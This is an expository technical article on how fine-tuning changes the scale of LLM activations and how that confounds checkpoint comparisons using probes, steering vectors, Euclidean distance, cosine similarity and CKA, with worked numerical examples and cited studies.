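# How fine-tuning changes activation scale, and how this distorts comparisons between model checkpoints

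## Activations, their scale and the problem of comparing two checkpoints

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. It has a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers study activations to find out what a model represents and where its behaviour comes from. A common method is to compare them before and after further training, using magnitudes such as the length of a vector, the size of a score or the gap between two groups. But further training can also make all the activations larger or smaller, or inflate a few of them, so a measured difference may come from the change of scale alone.

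### Base models and tuned models

A checkpoint is one saved set of a model's weights. Developers first train a base model to continue text from a large corpus, then train it further to produce a tuned model. Instruction tuning uses prompts paired with good replies, so that the model answers a request instead of continuing it. In reinforcement learning, the model generates replies, a reward scores them, and each update makes high-scoring replies more likely. The reward may come from a second model trained on human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a maths answer is correct. Distillation trains the model on the outputs of another model, usually a stronger one.

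One base model can have several fine-tuned versions. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares Llama-3.1-8B with its official instruct version and with a version whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) covers Qwen2.5 base models, their instruct versions and versions distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

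A base model and the models fine-tuned from it normally have the same layers and the same number of coordinates per layer, so a researcher can subtract one model's activations from another's, entry by entry. But the activations may not be on the same scale, because the usual training objectives are computed from the model's outputs and contain no term that keeps the internal activations at their original size.

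### The residual stream and its growth

The usual object of comparison is the residual stream, the running sum of layer outputs that a transformer carries for each token. Its value at one layer and one token is an activation vector, h. Each layer updates it in two steps, first with the output of an attention sublayer, which brings in information from other tokens, and then with that of a feed-forward sublayer (MLP), which processes each token separately:

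h′ = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h″ = h′ + MLP(Norm(h′))

The activation norm is the length of an activation vector, √(h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²). It tends to grow with depth because each layer adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives that if each addition has length 1 and the additions are independent, with no preferred direction, the expected squared norm after L additions is L, so the norm is about √L. After 64 additions, the norm is about 8, and another addition of length 1 at right angles to the vector turns it by about 7 degrees. The second addition, if also at right angles, would have turned it by 45 degrees.

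Trained models could offset this with larger weights in later layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, point out that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, works against that. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems and found that the stream grew quickly and the layer outputs more slowly. Each layer's relative contribution dropped sharply around the middle of the network and rose again only in the last few layers.

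Activation scale can grow steeply and unevenly across layers. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that the root-mean-square activation in OLMo-2 1B rises about eightfold from early to late layers. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that the norm in a 2-billion-parameter model rises from about 75 at layer 22 to about 188 at layer 24. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, *Selective Steering* (2026) found fast growth in the early layers, a stable middle and a steep rise near the output. Harmful and harmless prompts had similar norm profiles in that model, so the norm did little to distinguish them.

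### What RMSNorm removes

The Norm in the two equations is, in most current models, RMSNorm. It divides an activation vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain:

RMSNorm(h)ᵢ = gᵢ · hᵢ / √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d)

The vector (3, 4) has a root-mean-square size of 3.54. Dividing the vector by that size, with gains of 1, gives (0.85, 1.13). The vector (30, 40) gives the same result. A sublayer's output therefore depends far more on the direction of the stream than on its size, as McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) write in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*.

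Two checkpoints can compute the same function even if their activations differ in scale at every layer. Suppose a model built as above has an output layer that does not share its weights with the token embeddings. Multiplying the embeddings and everything the sublayers add to the residual stream by 1.2 makes every activation vector in the stream 20% longer. Every RMSNorm, including the one before the output layer, divides this factor out again (leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero), so the predictions do not change.

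Scale still matters when only part of the model changes. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes that the same update can substantially rotate a short activation vector and hardly move a long one. If fine-tuning doubles the residual stream's norm at layer 10 and leaves the later updates unchanged, those updates rotate the stream roughly half as much. A larger norm is harmless to the computation only if the later updates grow along with it, and a researcher cannot tell whether they have from the norm at one layer.

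### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

A few coordinates often account for most of a vector's norm. An outlier dimension is a coordinate whose variance across many inputs is far above the average. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) set the cut-off at five times the average. The highest variance they found in any dimension was 3,511.82 in GPT-2 and 4.87 in BERT, an older model with a different design.

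These coordinates affect a model's predictions, so a comparison can't treat them as noise and drop them. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, tested this in the last layer of eight models. They used a different criterion, counting a coordinate as an outlier if its median value ranked among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer. Llama-3-8B had twelve. Setting those twelve to zero cut its next-token accuracy from 49.2% to 41.8%, while zeroing a comparable number of random coordinates never lowered any model's accuracy by more than 0.1%. In most of the models, the outlier coordinates raised the probability of frequent words such as "the".

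A massive activation is a single value at a single token. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, proposed a test with two parts, and a value must pass both:

- its absolute size is above 100;
- it is at least about 1,000 times the median absolute value in its token's vector.

In LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. A vector of 4,096 coordinates, all of size 0.2, has a norm of about 13. If one coordinate changes to 2,622, the norm rises to about 2,622, and the other coordinates have almost no effect on it. Values this large occur in a few fixed coordinates, at the first token and, in some models, also at full stops, line breaks and words like "and". In LLaMA2-7B and 13B, these coordinates differ from those of the outlier features that the team identified using an earlier definition.

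They also act as constants. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their average values instead left accuracy at 68.94%. So the model depends on the largest numbers in the residual stream, but they carry almost no information about the particular text.

Massive activations remain common in newer models. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, found that 20 of 24 recent checkpoints passed the test. Qwen2.5-1.5B failed despite a peak of 7,968, because the median in that vector was 13.9 and the ratio was only about 574. McClendon and colleagues add that the absolute thresholds do not transfer to small models, which show the same pattern at lower values. Comparisons between checkpoints should report the values themselves rather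 than a pass or fail, because a drop in the ratio from 1,050 to 950 means very little but turns a pass into a fail.

### How massive activations arise and persist

Massive activations appear abruptly. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces them in Qwen3-4B to layer 7. Before that layer, the first token's values are ordinary. At layer 7, the first token's vector is large in the coordinates where the RMSNorm gains are large, so the normalization step amplifies it more than other tokens' vectors. The feed-forward sublayer then makes it many times larger.

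*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains how a feed-forward sublayer can produce a spike, a very large activation in certain coordinates. The sublayer multiplies two linear projections of the same input. When the weights of both projections point in the same direction, the output grows with the square of the input's alignment with that direction. In Llama 2 7B this happens in the fourth of 64 blocks, counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately. Later blocks add values two to three orders of magnitude smaller to the same coordinates, so the spike hardly changes until block 62 adds a value of similar size and opposite sign, which cancels it.

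The pattern is different in hybrid models, which alternate ordinary attention with a linear form that takes less compute. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that the spikes in these models appear just before the ordinary attention layers.

The persistence of the first token's norm across layers matters when comparing checkpoints. Changing the weights of one early feed-forward sublayer can alter that norm at nearly every later layer, and a plot of norms by depth would then appear to show a change throughout the network.

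### The tools that researchers apply to activations

Most comparisons use one of four kinds of tool. One is the probe, a linear classifier that predicts a property of the input from an activation vector. For example, Reblitz-Richardson trained probes to distinguish sentences like "She betrayed the woman" from sentences like "She greeted the woman".

A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. It is often the difference between the average activations of two groups of texts, and it can also be used for monitoring. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes *persona vectors*, which are vectors of this type that correspond to character traits. A steering vector's effect depends on its relative strength, which is its size divided by the norm of the activation it is added to, so *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for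 Activation Steering* (2026) sets the strength as a fraction of each activation's norm.

Similarity scores compare two sets of activations with a single number. The best known is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced for neural networks. CKA measures how similar the activations are for each pair of inputs within each model, then scores how closely the two models' patterns of similarity agree, from 0 to 1.

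A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent. It has a direction and a degree of activity on each input, and researchers try to interpret what it means.

### A confound: the honesty direction

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in the residual stream that separates honest from dishonest statements, similar to the "truthfulness direction" that Du and colleagues computed as a difference of averages in base and tuned models. The average projection of activations onto this direction is 5 in the base model and 6 in the chat model. The researcher would naturally report that chat training strengthened the representation of honesty by 20%.

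The projection of an activation h onto a direction of length 1 is the norm of h times the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the base model's activations have a norm of 50 and a cosine of 0.10 with the direction, so their projection is 5. If the chat model's activations have a norm of 60 and the same cosine, their projection is 6. The projection grew only because every activation in the chat model is 20% longer, and the projection onto a direction for French grammar would also have grown by 20% if its cosine also stayed the same. Scale is a confound here, meaning a second factor that changed together with the one under study and produces the same measurement.

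Scale and direction can also change together. If the projection rises to 7.5 and the norm to 60, the cosine is 0.125. The projection has then grown by a factor of 1.5, which is the product of 1.2 from scale and 1.25 from direction. The change in direction is real, but it alone would have raised the projection by 25%, half the 50% increase the researcher measured.

Reblitz-Richardson documents this confound between layers of one model. The study added random noise to activations and recorded the level at which a probe's accuracy fell below 60%. Late layers seemed to tolerate 7 to 15 times as much noise as early ones, but the ratio shrank to about 2 once the noise was proportional to each layer's root-mean-square size. The paper still recommends raw noise levels for comparisons within a layer, on the assumption that a layer's scale is fixed. That assumption holds within a single checkpoint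 but can fail between checkpoints. The paper's results suggest this, since the same correction removed most of the apparent change over the course of training.

A difference between checkpoints can be misleading even when activation scale does not explain it. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that probes for honest and dishonest conditions improved after fine-tuning in all five models tested. AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, rose by 0.162 to 0.275. Scaling up all activations by the same factor would not change that ranking. But the paper warns that the gain may reflect other traces of fine-tuning in the activations rather than a stronger representation of honesty.

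### Five kinds of change

"The activations are larger" can therefore describe quite different changes. Let R be the matrix whose rows are the activation vectors of many tokens. The table shows five changes, each applied to token A with vector (3, 4) and token B with vector (1, 2).

| Change | Rule | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform scaling | multiply all of R by one number, here 2 | (6, 8) | (2, 4) |
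| Separate scaling of each coordinate | multiply each column by its own number, here 1 and 10 | (3, 40) | (1, 20) |
| Shift of the mean | add one fixed vector to every row, here (5, 0) | (8, 4) | (6, 2) |
| Rotation | turn every row by the same angle, here 90° | (−4, 3) | (−2, 1) |
| Change in a few tokens | alter some rows only, here A by a factor of 100 | (300, 400) | (1, 2) |

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes what such maps preserve. Rotation preserves the distances and angles between token vectors. Uniform scaling preserves the angles and multiplies all distances by the same number. Shifting the mean preserves distances but changes angles. Scaling coordinates separately generally preserves neither. The scheme doesn't cover changes to only a few tokens, because each of its maps treats all inputs alike.

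Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity score should ignore uniform scaling but not separate scaling of each coordinate. A score that ignored both rotation and separate scaling would ignore every invertible linear map. With more coordinates than inputs, it would then give the same result for all full-rank sets of activations. They also found that networks trained from different random starts agree in their few directions of largest variance. The relative scale of different directions therefore contains some information, and a correction that equalizes all coordinates removes part of it.

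Changes in a few tokens can distort an average over all of them. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B the norm at the first position spikes by a factor of 310 at layer 2. Leaving out that token widened the gap between the paper's measure of the model's effective depth and a reference value from 24% to 41%. Tuning can affect such spikes too. In the hybrid model Kimi Linear, Su and colleagues saw spikes at closely matching layers in the base and instruct checkpoints, but their sizes differed.

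Rotating activation vectors leaves their norms unchanged but changes the spread of individual coordinates. A 2023 article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for interpretability research, reports the effect of a random rotation on a residual stream with extreme coordinates. The kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, fell to almost exactly 3, the value for a normal distribution. If two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 1, rotating the vectors by 45 degrees gives both a standard deviation of about 7.1. A researcher who compared two checkpoints that differed only by this rotation, coordinate by coordinate, would record a shrinking outlier dimension and a sevenfold growth in its neighbour, although no activation vector had changed length.

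## What the mathematics says about each comparison method

Suppose a tuned model's activations at some layer are exactly the base model's activations on the same text with one of four transforms applied. Uniform scaling turns an activation vector h into ch, a mean shift turns it into h + m, a rotation turns it into Qh, and separate scaling of each coordinate turns it into Dh, where D is a diagonal matrix with one factor per coordinate. Anyone who knew the transform could undo it and recover the base model's activations exactly, so the tuned model's activations contain the same information. Most comparison methods will still show a difference for at least one of these transforms.

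### Probes

A probe computes a score s = w · h by multiplying each coordinate of the activation h by a learned weight and adding the results. It flags the input if the score is above a threshold. Suppose a probe trained on the base model has a threshold of 3 and gives a harmless prompt a score of 2 and a harmful prompt a score of 4.

Uniform scaling multiplies every score by c, because w · (ch) = c(w · h). If the tuned model's activations are 1.6 times as long, the scores of 2 and 4 become 3.2 and 6.4, and the probe flags both prompts. If they are 0.7 times as long, the scores become 1.4 and 2.8, and it flags neither. The AUC is the same in all three cases, because the harmful prompt always has the higher score. Lower accuracy at the old threshold therefore doesn't show that the probe has stopped working. But a monitor that keeps that threshold now makes errors, which AUC doesn't measure.

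Scaling also changes the probe's apparent confidence. A logistic probe converts the distance from the threshold into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−(s−3)). The harmful prompt gets a probability of 0.73 in the base model and 0.97 after scaling by 1.6, although the model separates the two prompts no better than before.

A mean shift adds the same amount, w · m, to every score. If that amount is 1.5, the scores become 3.5 and 5.5. Again, both prompts are above the threshold and the AUC is unchanged. Moving the threshold to 4.5 corrects the shift, and moving it to 4.8 corrects the scaling by 1.6. A threshold of zero would need no correction for uniform scaling, but a probe trained on activations with a non-zero mean rarely has a threshold of zero.

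A change in activation scale is guaranteed to leave AUC unchanged only if every score comes from the same checkpoint and every activation grows by the same factor. If the tuned model's activations are 2.5 times as long, a harmless prompt that scored 2 on the base model scores 5 on the tuned model, which is higher than the base model's score of 4 for a harmful prompt. This misranking would lower an AUC computed on pooled scores from both models.

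The other two maps can change the ranking within one checkpoint. With probe weights of (1, 1), a harmful activation of (4, 0) and a harmless one of (0, 2) again score 4 and 2. Multiplying only the second coordinate by 3 raises the harmless score to 6. Rotating both vectors 90 degrees clockwise instead gives (0, −4) and (2, 0), with scores of −4 and 2. In both cases the harmless activation now scores higher than the harmful one, so no new threshold can flag the harmful one without also flagging the harmless one.

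Training a new probe on the tuned model avoids these problems almost entirely. Any base probe w has a tuned-model equivalent with identical scores: w/c after uniform scaling, D⁻¹w after separate scaling (provided no factor is zero), Qw after rotation, and w with a different threshold after a mean shift. Scale still matters through the penalty on large weights that most training procedures include. If activations are 1.6 times as long, weights 1/1.6 as large give the same scores, so the same penalty coefficient is effectively 1.6² = 2.56 times weaker. A new probe can therefore perform slightly differently on the tuned model simply because the penalty constrained its training less.

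### Steering vectors

If a steering vector v is at right angles to the activation h, adding it turns the activation by an angle φ with

tan φ = |v| / |h|

A vector of size 10 turns an activation of norm 100 by 5.7 degrees and one of norm 140 by 4.1 degrees. Turning the longer activation by 5.7 degrees would take a vector of size 14. A researcher who applied the same vector at the same size to both checkpoints might conclude that tuning had made the model more resistant to steering, when the smaller turn was due only to its longer activations.

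A mean shift can have the same effect. Adding a fixed vector of length 98 at right angles to an activation of norm 100 increases the norm to 140. If the steering vector is at right angles to both the original activation and the added vector, it again turns the activation by only 4.1 degrees.

If a researcher computes the vector as a difference of averages within the tuned model, a mean shift cancels in the subtraction. Uniform scaling multiplies the vector and the activations by the same c, so their relative strength is unchanged. Neither result holds for a vector v taken from the base model, and its direction may also be wrong. If fine-tuning rotates the activations by Q, the tuned model's version of the vector is Qv, and v may now point towards a different property. If fine-tuning scales each coordinate separately, the tuned version is Dv, where D is the diagonal matrix of scaling factors.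 For v = (1, 1) and factors of 1 and 10, the tuned version is (1, 10), which is 39 degrees from v.

### What RMSNorm cancels

The angle matters because the next sublayer receives the residual stream through RMSNorm. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019), which introduced the method, derives its insensitivity to scale from the fact that, for positive c, the root-mean-square size (RMS) of ch is c times that of h. Dividing by the RMS therefore cancels c, even if c differs from token to token. RMSNorm does not cancel a shift, such as adding 5 to every coordinate. LayerNorm, the older method, does, because it first subtracts the average of a vector's own coordinates. With gains of 1, LayerNorm turns both (3, 4) and (8, 9) into (−1, 1), while RMSNorm turns them into (0.85, 1.13) and (0.94, 1.06).

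Scale still affects the computation after this step, because the sublayer adds its output u to the stream at its original scale. The result is

ch + u = c(h + u/c)

Its direction is the one that the base model would have produced with an output only 1/c as large.

Later layers can only partly compensate for a larger residual-stream norm. As *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* points out, normalization discards each token's norm before the sublayer computes its output. Larger weights can therefore match the new norm on average across tokens, but not for each token. If fine-tuning increases the norm more for some tokens than for others, the later layers will have too little influence on the tokens with the largest norms and too much on those with the smallest.

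Scale also affects further training. McClendon and colleagues note that the gradient passing back through a normalization step is proportional to 1/RMS. When they zeroed large coordinates one at a time, gradient size times RMS stayed nearly constant, between 0.89 and 0.95. A token whose activation is twice as long therefore passes back about half as much gradient through that step. As a result, a second round of fine-tuning can affect two checkpoints differently even if they make the same predictions.

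### Large coordinates and learned gains

A single large coordinate raises a vector's RMS, so dividing by the RMS shrinks every other coordinate more. Suppose a vector has 4,095 ordinary coordinates of unit variance and one coordinate equal to 100. Its RMS is 1.86, and normalization shrinks the ordinary coordinates to 0.54 of their original size. If fine-tuning raises the large coordinate to 1,000, the RMS becomes 15.7 and the ordinary coordinates shrink to 0.064 of their original size. The sublayer then receives them at about an eighth of the size it received before fine-tuning, although their raw values have not changed.

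In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that models rely on this effect to control the size of their other activations. They trained 2-billion-parameter models from scratch with a cap on the residual stream's values. With ordinary attention, training diverged when the cap was 100 or lower, and a cap of 1,000 slightly worsened the final loss.

*Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (Cheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how changing a massive activation affects the next block. Setting the massive activation of selected tokens to 2.5 times the largest value present reduced the next block's attention and feed-forward outputs for those tokens to 0.50 and 0.52 of their normal size. Setting it to zero raised them to between 1.3 and 1.5 times normal. The model was a video generator, but it also normalizes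 each block's input, so the arithmetic is the same.

Full fine-tuning can also update the learned gains, so two checkpoints with identical residual streams can still give their sublayers different inputs. Qiu and colleagues found that most gains in one of their models were close to 1, while the gain on its persistent outlier coordinate fell as low as 0.004. In the example above, the coordinate of 1,000 is about 64 after division. A gain of 0.004 reduces it to 0.26, and a gain of 0.006 would reduce it to 0.38.

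The reverse happened when Qiu and colleagues trained a variant with an extra learned multiplier on each coordinate before RMSNorm. The largest activation fell from 2,800 to 640, yet the final loss was slightly better. The multipliers now did the rescaling that had relied on large activations; in one coordinate, the multiplier was 7.19 and the gain after it was 0.06. A comparison of the two residual streams would show outliers shrinking by about three quarters, even though the model still performed the same rescaling.

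### Euclidean distance

The most direct comparison takes the same token's activation in the base model, a, and in the tuned model, b, and measures the length of b − a. If θ is the angle between them, the squared distance is |a|² + |b|² − 2|a||b| cos θ. Adding and subtracting 2|a||b| separates it into two parts:

|b − a|² = (|b| − |a|)² + 2|a||b|(1 − cos θ)

The first part is zero if the norms are equal, and the second is zero if the directions are equal. A distance of 20% of |a| can come from pure scaling by 1.2, which makes the first part 0.04|a|² and the second zero. It can also come from a pure rotation of 11.5 degrees, for which cos θ is 0.98. A report that fine-tuning "changed the activations by 20%" is therefore consistent with either scaling or rotation.

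The second part also depends on scale, because it contains the product |a||b|. If the tuned activation is 1.5 times as long and turned by 11.5 degrees, the squared distance is 0.25 + 0.06 = 0.31 in units of |a|². The rotation contributes 0.06, compared with 0.04 when the lengths are equal, and the difference in length accounts for about 80% of the total. The angle is a better measure of a change in direction because it does not depend on length.

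Averages over tokens give the longest vectors the most weight. Suppose one token in 100 has an activation vector 300 times as long as the others, as the first token of a text often does. If fine-tuning changes that vector's length by 1% and leaves the other 99 vectors unchanged, the root-mean-square distance over all 100 is 30% of an ordinary vector's length.

Uniform scaling also stretches the distances between inputs within one checkpoint. If two groups of prompts are 20% further apart after tuning, researchers therefore need to check whether all prompts are 20% further apart.

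### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity, cos θ = a · b / (|a||b|), divides out both norms, so uniform scaling does not affect it. It is less reliable when all the vectors share a large component.

Take two unrelated inputs whose activations share one coordinate of value M and have 4,095 other coordinates that vary independently around zero with unit variance. The products of the unrelated coordinates roughly cancel, so the dot product is about M². Each squared norm is about M² + 4,095, and the cosine is therefore about

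M² / (M² + 4,095)

For M = 100 this is 0.71, and for M = 1,000 it is 0.996. If fine-tuning increased one coordinate from 100 to 1,000 and left the other 4,095 unchanged, those 4,095 would still distinguish between inputs as well as before, but all pairs of inputs would look almost identical by this measure. A researcher might then wrongly report that the tuned model had stopped distinguishing between them.

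Cosines between checkpoints can be just as misleading, because one large coordinate can make two activations that match everywhere else score lower than two that match only in that coordinate. For example, an activation might have one large coordinate and 4,095 others with a typical size of 1. If the large coordinate is 1,000 in both the base and tuned models, and fine-tuning replaces the other values with unrelated ones of the same size, the cosine is still 0.996 (an angle of about 5 degrees). If the other values are unchanged but the large coordinate is 100 in one model and 1,000 in the other, the cosine is only 0.875 (29 degrees).

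Averaging over tokens increases the effect of a shared component on cosine similarity. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, show that when each input's vector is the average of its n token activations, the shared component remains while the squared size of the independent component falls by a factor of n. With M = 100, the expected cosine rises from 0.71 for single tokens to 0.96 for averages of ten and 0.996 for averages of a hundred. Averaging over a hundred tokens raises the cosine as much as a tenfold increase in the shared coordinate would.

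The effect is large in real models. Mitra and Kumar compared solutions to 164 programming problems in four languages and measured how close Python was to the others in four code models. The ratio of text lengths alone explained 52% to 75% of the variation in closeness. The same problem can arise between checkpoints if a researcher gives the base model plain text and the tuned model text in its chat template, which adds tokens.

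### Linear CKA

Linear CKA compares whole sets of activations. Let X hold the base model's activations and Y the tuned model's, with one row per token and one column per coordinate, after subtracting each column's mean. Kornblith and colleagues define

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Up to a constant, YᵀX contains the covariance of every tuned coordinate with every base coordinate.

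Three invariances follow from this formula. Subtracting the column means removes any mean shift. Multiplying Y by c multiplies both the numerator and ‖YᵀY‖ by c², so the factors cancel. A rotation changes the individual entries of YᵀX and YᵀY but not the sum of their squares. Scaling each coordinate by a different factor produces no such cancellation.

These properties have helped CKA identify corresponding layers across networks. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image networks from different random starts and tested whether each layer's closest match in another network was the corresponding layer. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for the methods based on canonical correlation. However, the networks were small convolutional models, and the test used only the ranking of layers, so a method could do well even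 if its scores meant little in themselves.

Written in terms of principal components (the directions along which activations vary, ordered by variance), the formula shows what the scores depend on. Let λᵢ be the variance of the base model's i-th component, μⱼ that of the tuned model's j-th component, and rᵢⱼ the correlation between the two over the inputs. Then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ rᵢⱼ² / (√Σλᵢ² · √Σμⱼ²)

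The weight of each match is a product of two variances, so a component with 100 times the variance in both models has 10,000 times the weight.

### How outliers decide a CKA score

Suppose two models share one coordinate of variance 4,000 and have 4,000 other coordinates of variance 1, each unrelated to anything in the other model. The shared coordinate holds exactly half of each model's total variance. With unlimited data the formula gives

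CKA = 4,000² / (4,000² + 4,000) ≈ 0.9997

Even a variance of 63, less than 2% of the total, would bring the score to about 0.5.

Now suppose all the coordinates agree perfectly, but fine-tuning has raised the variance of one of them from 1 to 4,000. The numerator is 4,000 + 4,000, the denominator is about 253,000, and CKA is 0.03. An outlier in only one checkpoint can therefore make CKA low despite complete agreement. If both checkpoints share the outlier, CKA can be high even when everything else has changed completely.

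Variances of this size occur. A coordinate that reaches LLaMA2-7B's peak of 2,622 at one token in a thousand and is near zero otherwise has a variance of about 6,900. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that in models with very large mid-layer activations, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, one or two components explain 50% to 90% of the variance at those layers. In Llama-3-8B and an OLMo model, activations in that study reached only 30 to 40, and explaining the same share of variance required hundreds of components. The result for a model like Llama-3-8B probably depends on whether the sample includes first tokens, since the closely related Llama-3.1-8B has a very large norm at the first position.

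In *LastOPD*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that a few massive coordinates dominated the CKA between two language models of different sizes. The middle layers of Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B had a CKA of 0.99, although the models scored 24.5 and 82.9 on a set of maths problems. When the smaller model's activations were projected to the larger model's width, their cosine similarity with the larger model's activations was 0.88, but masking the massive coordinates reduced it to 0.29. Neither model was tuned from the other, so some of the remaining disagreement is to be expected, but the high scores were clearly a poor measure of what the two had in common.

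A single token can decide the score as well as a single coordinate. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compare a set of activations with a copy in which some points have moved a distance c in one direction. Let S be the points that have not moved relative to the rest, and ρ their share of the total, at most one half. As c grows, CKA approaches

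ρ/(1 − ρ) · |mean of S|² / (mean of |x|²) · √PR

where the participation ratio PR = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ² estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively occupy. For one point of typical length among 10,000, with a PR of 100, the limit is 0.001. A massive activation at a single token could do this if only one of the checkpoints had it. If both had it, the score would approach 1, again regardless of the other 9,999 tokens.

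The formula also covers groups of inputs. Suppose harmful prompts make up half of the sample and fine-tuning moves all their activations far in one direction. If the squared length of the other half's mean activation is 1% of the average squared length, and the PR is 100, CKA falls towards 0.1. Davari and colleagues prove that if a linear probe separates the two groups, one group can be moved in some direction so that the same probe still separates them with the same margin, so a low CKA does not imply that probes will fail.

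*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) reports that corrupting only 2% of the data points brought CKA close to zero as the corruption grew. Some researchers now remove outliers before computing CKA. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), for example, drops the five coordinates with the highest variance.

Low scores can also come from differences in how two networks store the same features. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating units can make linear CKA tend to zero between networks that compute the same function. Suppose two networks contain the same two independent features of equal variance, but one has 100 copies of the first feature and one of the second, while the other has one copy of the first and 100 of the second. Their CKA is 200/10,001, or about 0.02, although a later layer could read both features from either network.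 Noise that the network ignores can also lower CKA. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives that strong noise of this kind in one of two otherwise identical representations limits CKA to the order of √(k/P), for activations with k dimensions on P inputs.

### What a high CKA score allows

Activations can change considerably while CKA stays close to 1, even without outliers. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) shows that when a small perturbation is added to activations, the terms proportional to its size cancel between CKA's numerator and denominator, leaving only squared terms. For activations that vary equally in all directions, independent noise of relative size ε gives a CKA of 1/(1 + ε²). Noise a tenth as large as the activations gives 0.99, and noise a fifth as large gives 0.96. Activations can therefore move by 10%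 in Euclidean distance and change direction by almost 6 degrees, as much as the steering vector produced in the example above, while CKA remains at 0.99.

Davari and colleagues note that CKA does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so high scores between successive checkpoints do not guarantee a high score between the first and last. For example, a base model and its instruction-tuned version can have a CKA of 0.87, and the instruction-tuned version and a later reinforcement-learning checkpoint can also have a CKA of 0.87, while the base model and the reinforcement-learning checkpoint have a CKA of only 0.50.

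High CKA scores can also come from too little data. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) shows that standard CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated random matrices as the number of coordinates grows relative to the number of inputs. An approximation cited in the paper reduces to P/(P + N + 1) for two random matrices with P coordinates and N inputs. With 4,096 coordinates, unrelated data would score about 0.98 on 100 tokens, 0.80 on 1,000 and 0.29 on 10,000.

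This bias casts doubt on some published scores. Mitra and Kumar report a mean CKA of 0.9997 between English sentences and their French or German translations in Mistral-7B, and interpret it as genuine convergence between languages. But they computed CKA separately for each sentence pair, using only the tokens that both versions shared, which could be as few as three. With ten shared tokens and 4,096 coordinates, unrelated random activations would score about 0.997.

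A debiased version of CKA leaves out each input's similarity to itself. In tests by Murphy and colleagues, it stayed near zero for random matrices of every size, while the standard version rose to its maximum. But debiasing does not help with outliers. The value of 0.9997 for one shared coordinate was calculated for unlimited data, so a better estimate would only be closer to 0.9997.

*Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) proves that no estimator of CKA can be entirely free of bias. It studies a related distance that has an unbiased estimator because it omits the division by ‖XᵀX‖ and ‖YᵀY‖. Omitting that division also makes the distance sensitive to uniform scaling. If the tuned activations are exactly 1.2 times the base activations, every similarity between two inputs grows by a factor of 1.44, and the distance is 44% of the norm of the base model's kernel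 instead of zero. Using this distance to compare checkpoints would therefore bring back the scale confound that CKA's normalization removes.

### Effects of each change on each measurement

The entries assume that the tuned model's activations are an exact transform of the base model's, with a positive scaling factor c. A fixed probe or steering vector comes from the base model and is used without adjustment. For distances and cosines between checkpoints, the entries also assume that the rotation turns every vector by the same angle θ.

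| Measurement | Uniform scaling by c | Separate scaling of each coordinate | Mean shift by m | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of a fixed probe | multiplied by c | can change in any order | all move by w · m | can change in any order |
| AUC of a fixed probe | unchanged | can change | unchanged | can change |
| Threshold that restores the old decisions | old threshold times c | may not exist | old threshold plus w · m | may not exist |
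| Best AUC of a newly trained probe | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Turn from a small fixed steering vector | about 1/c as large | can change | can change | can change, as can the property affected |
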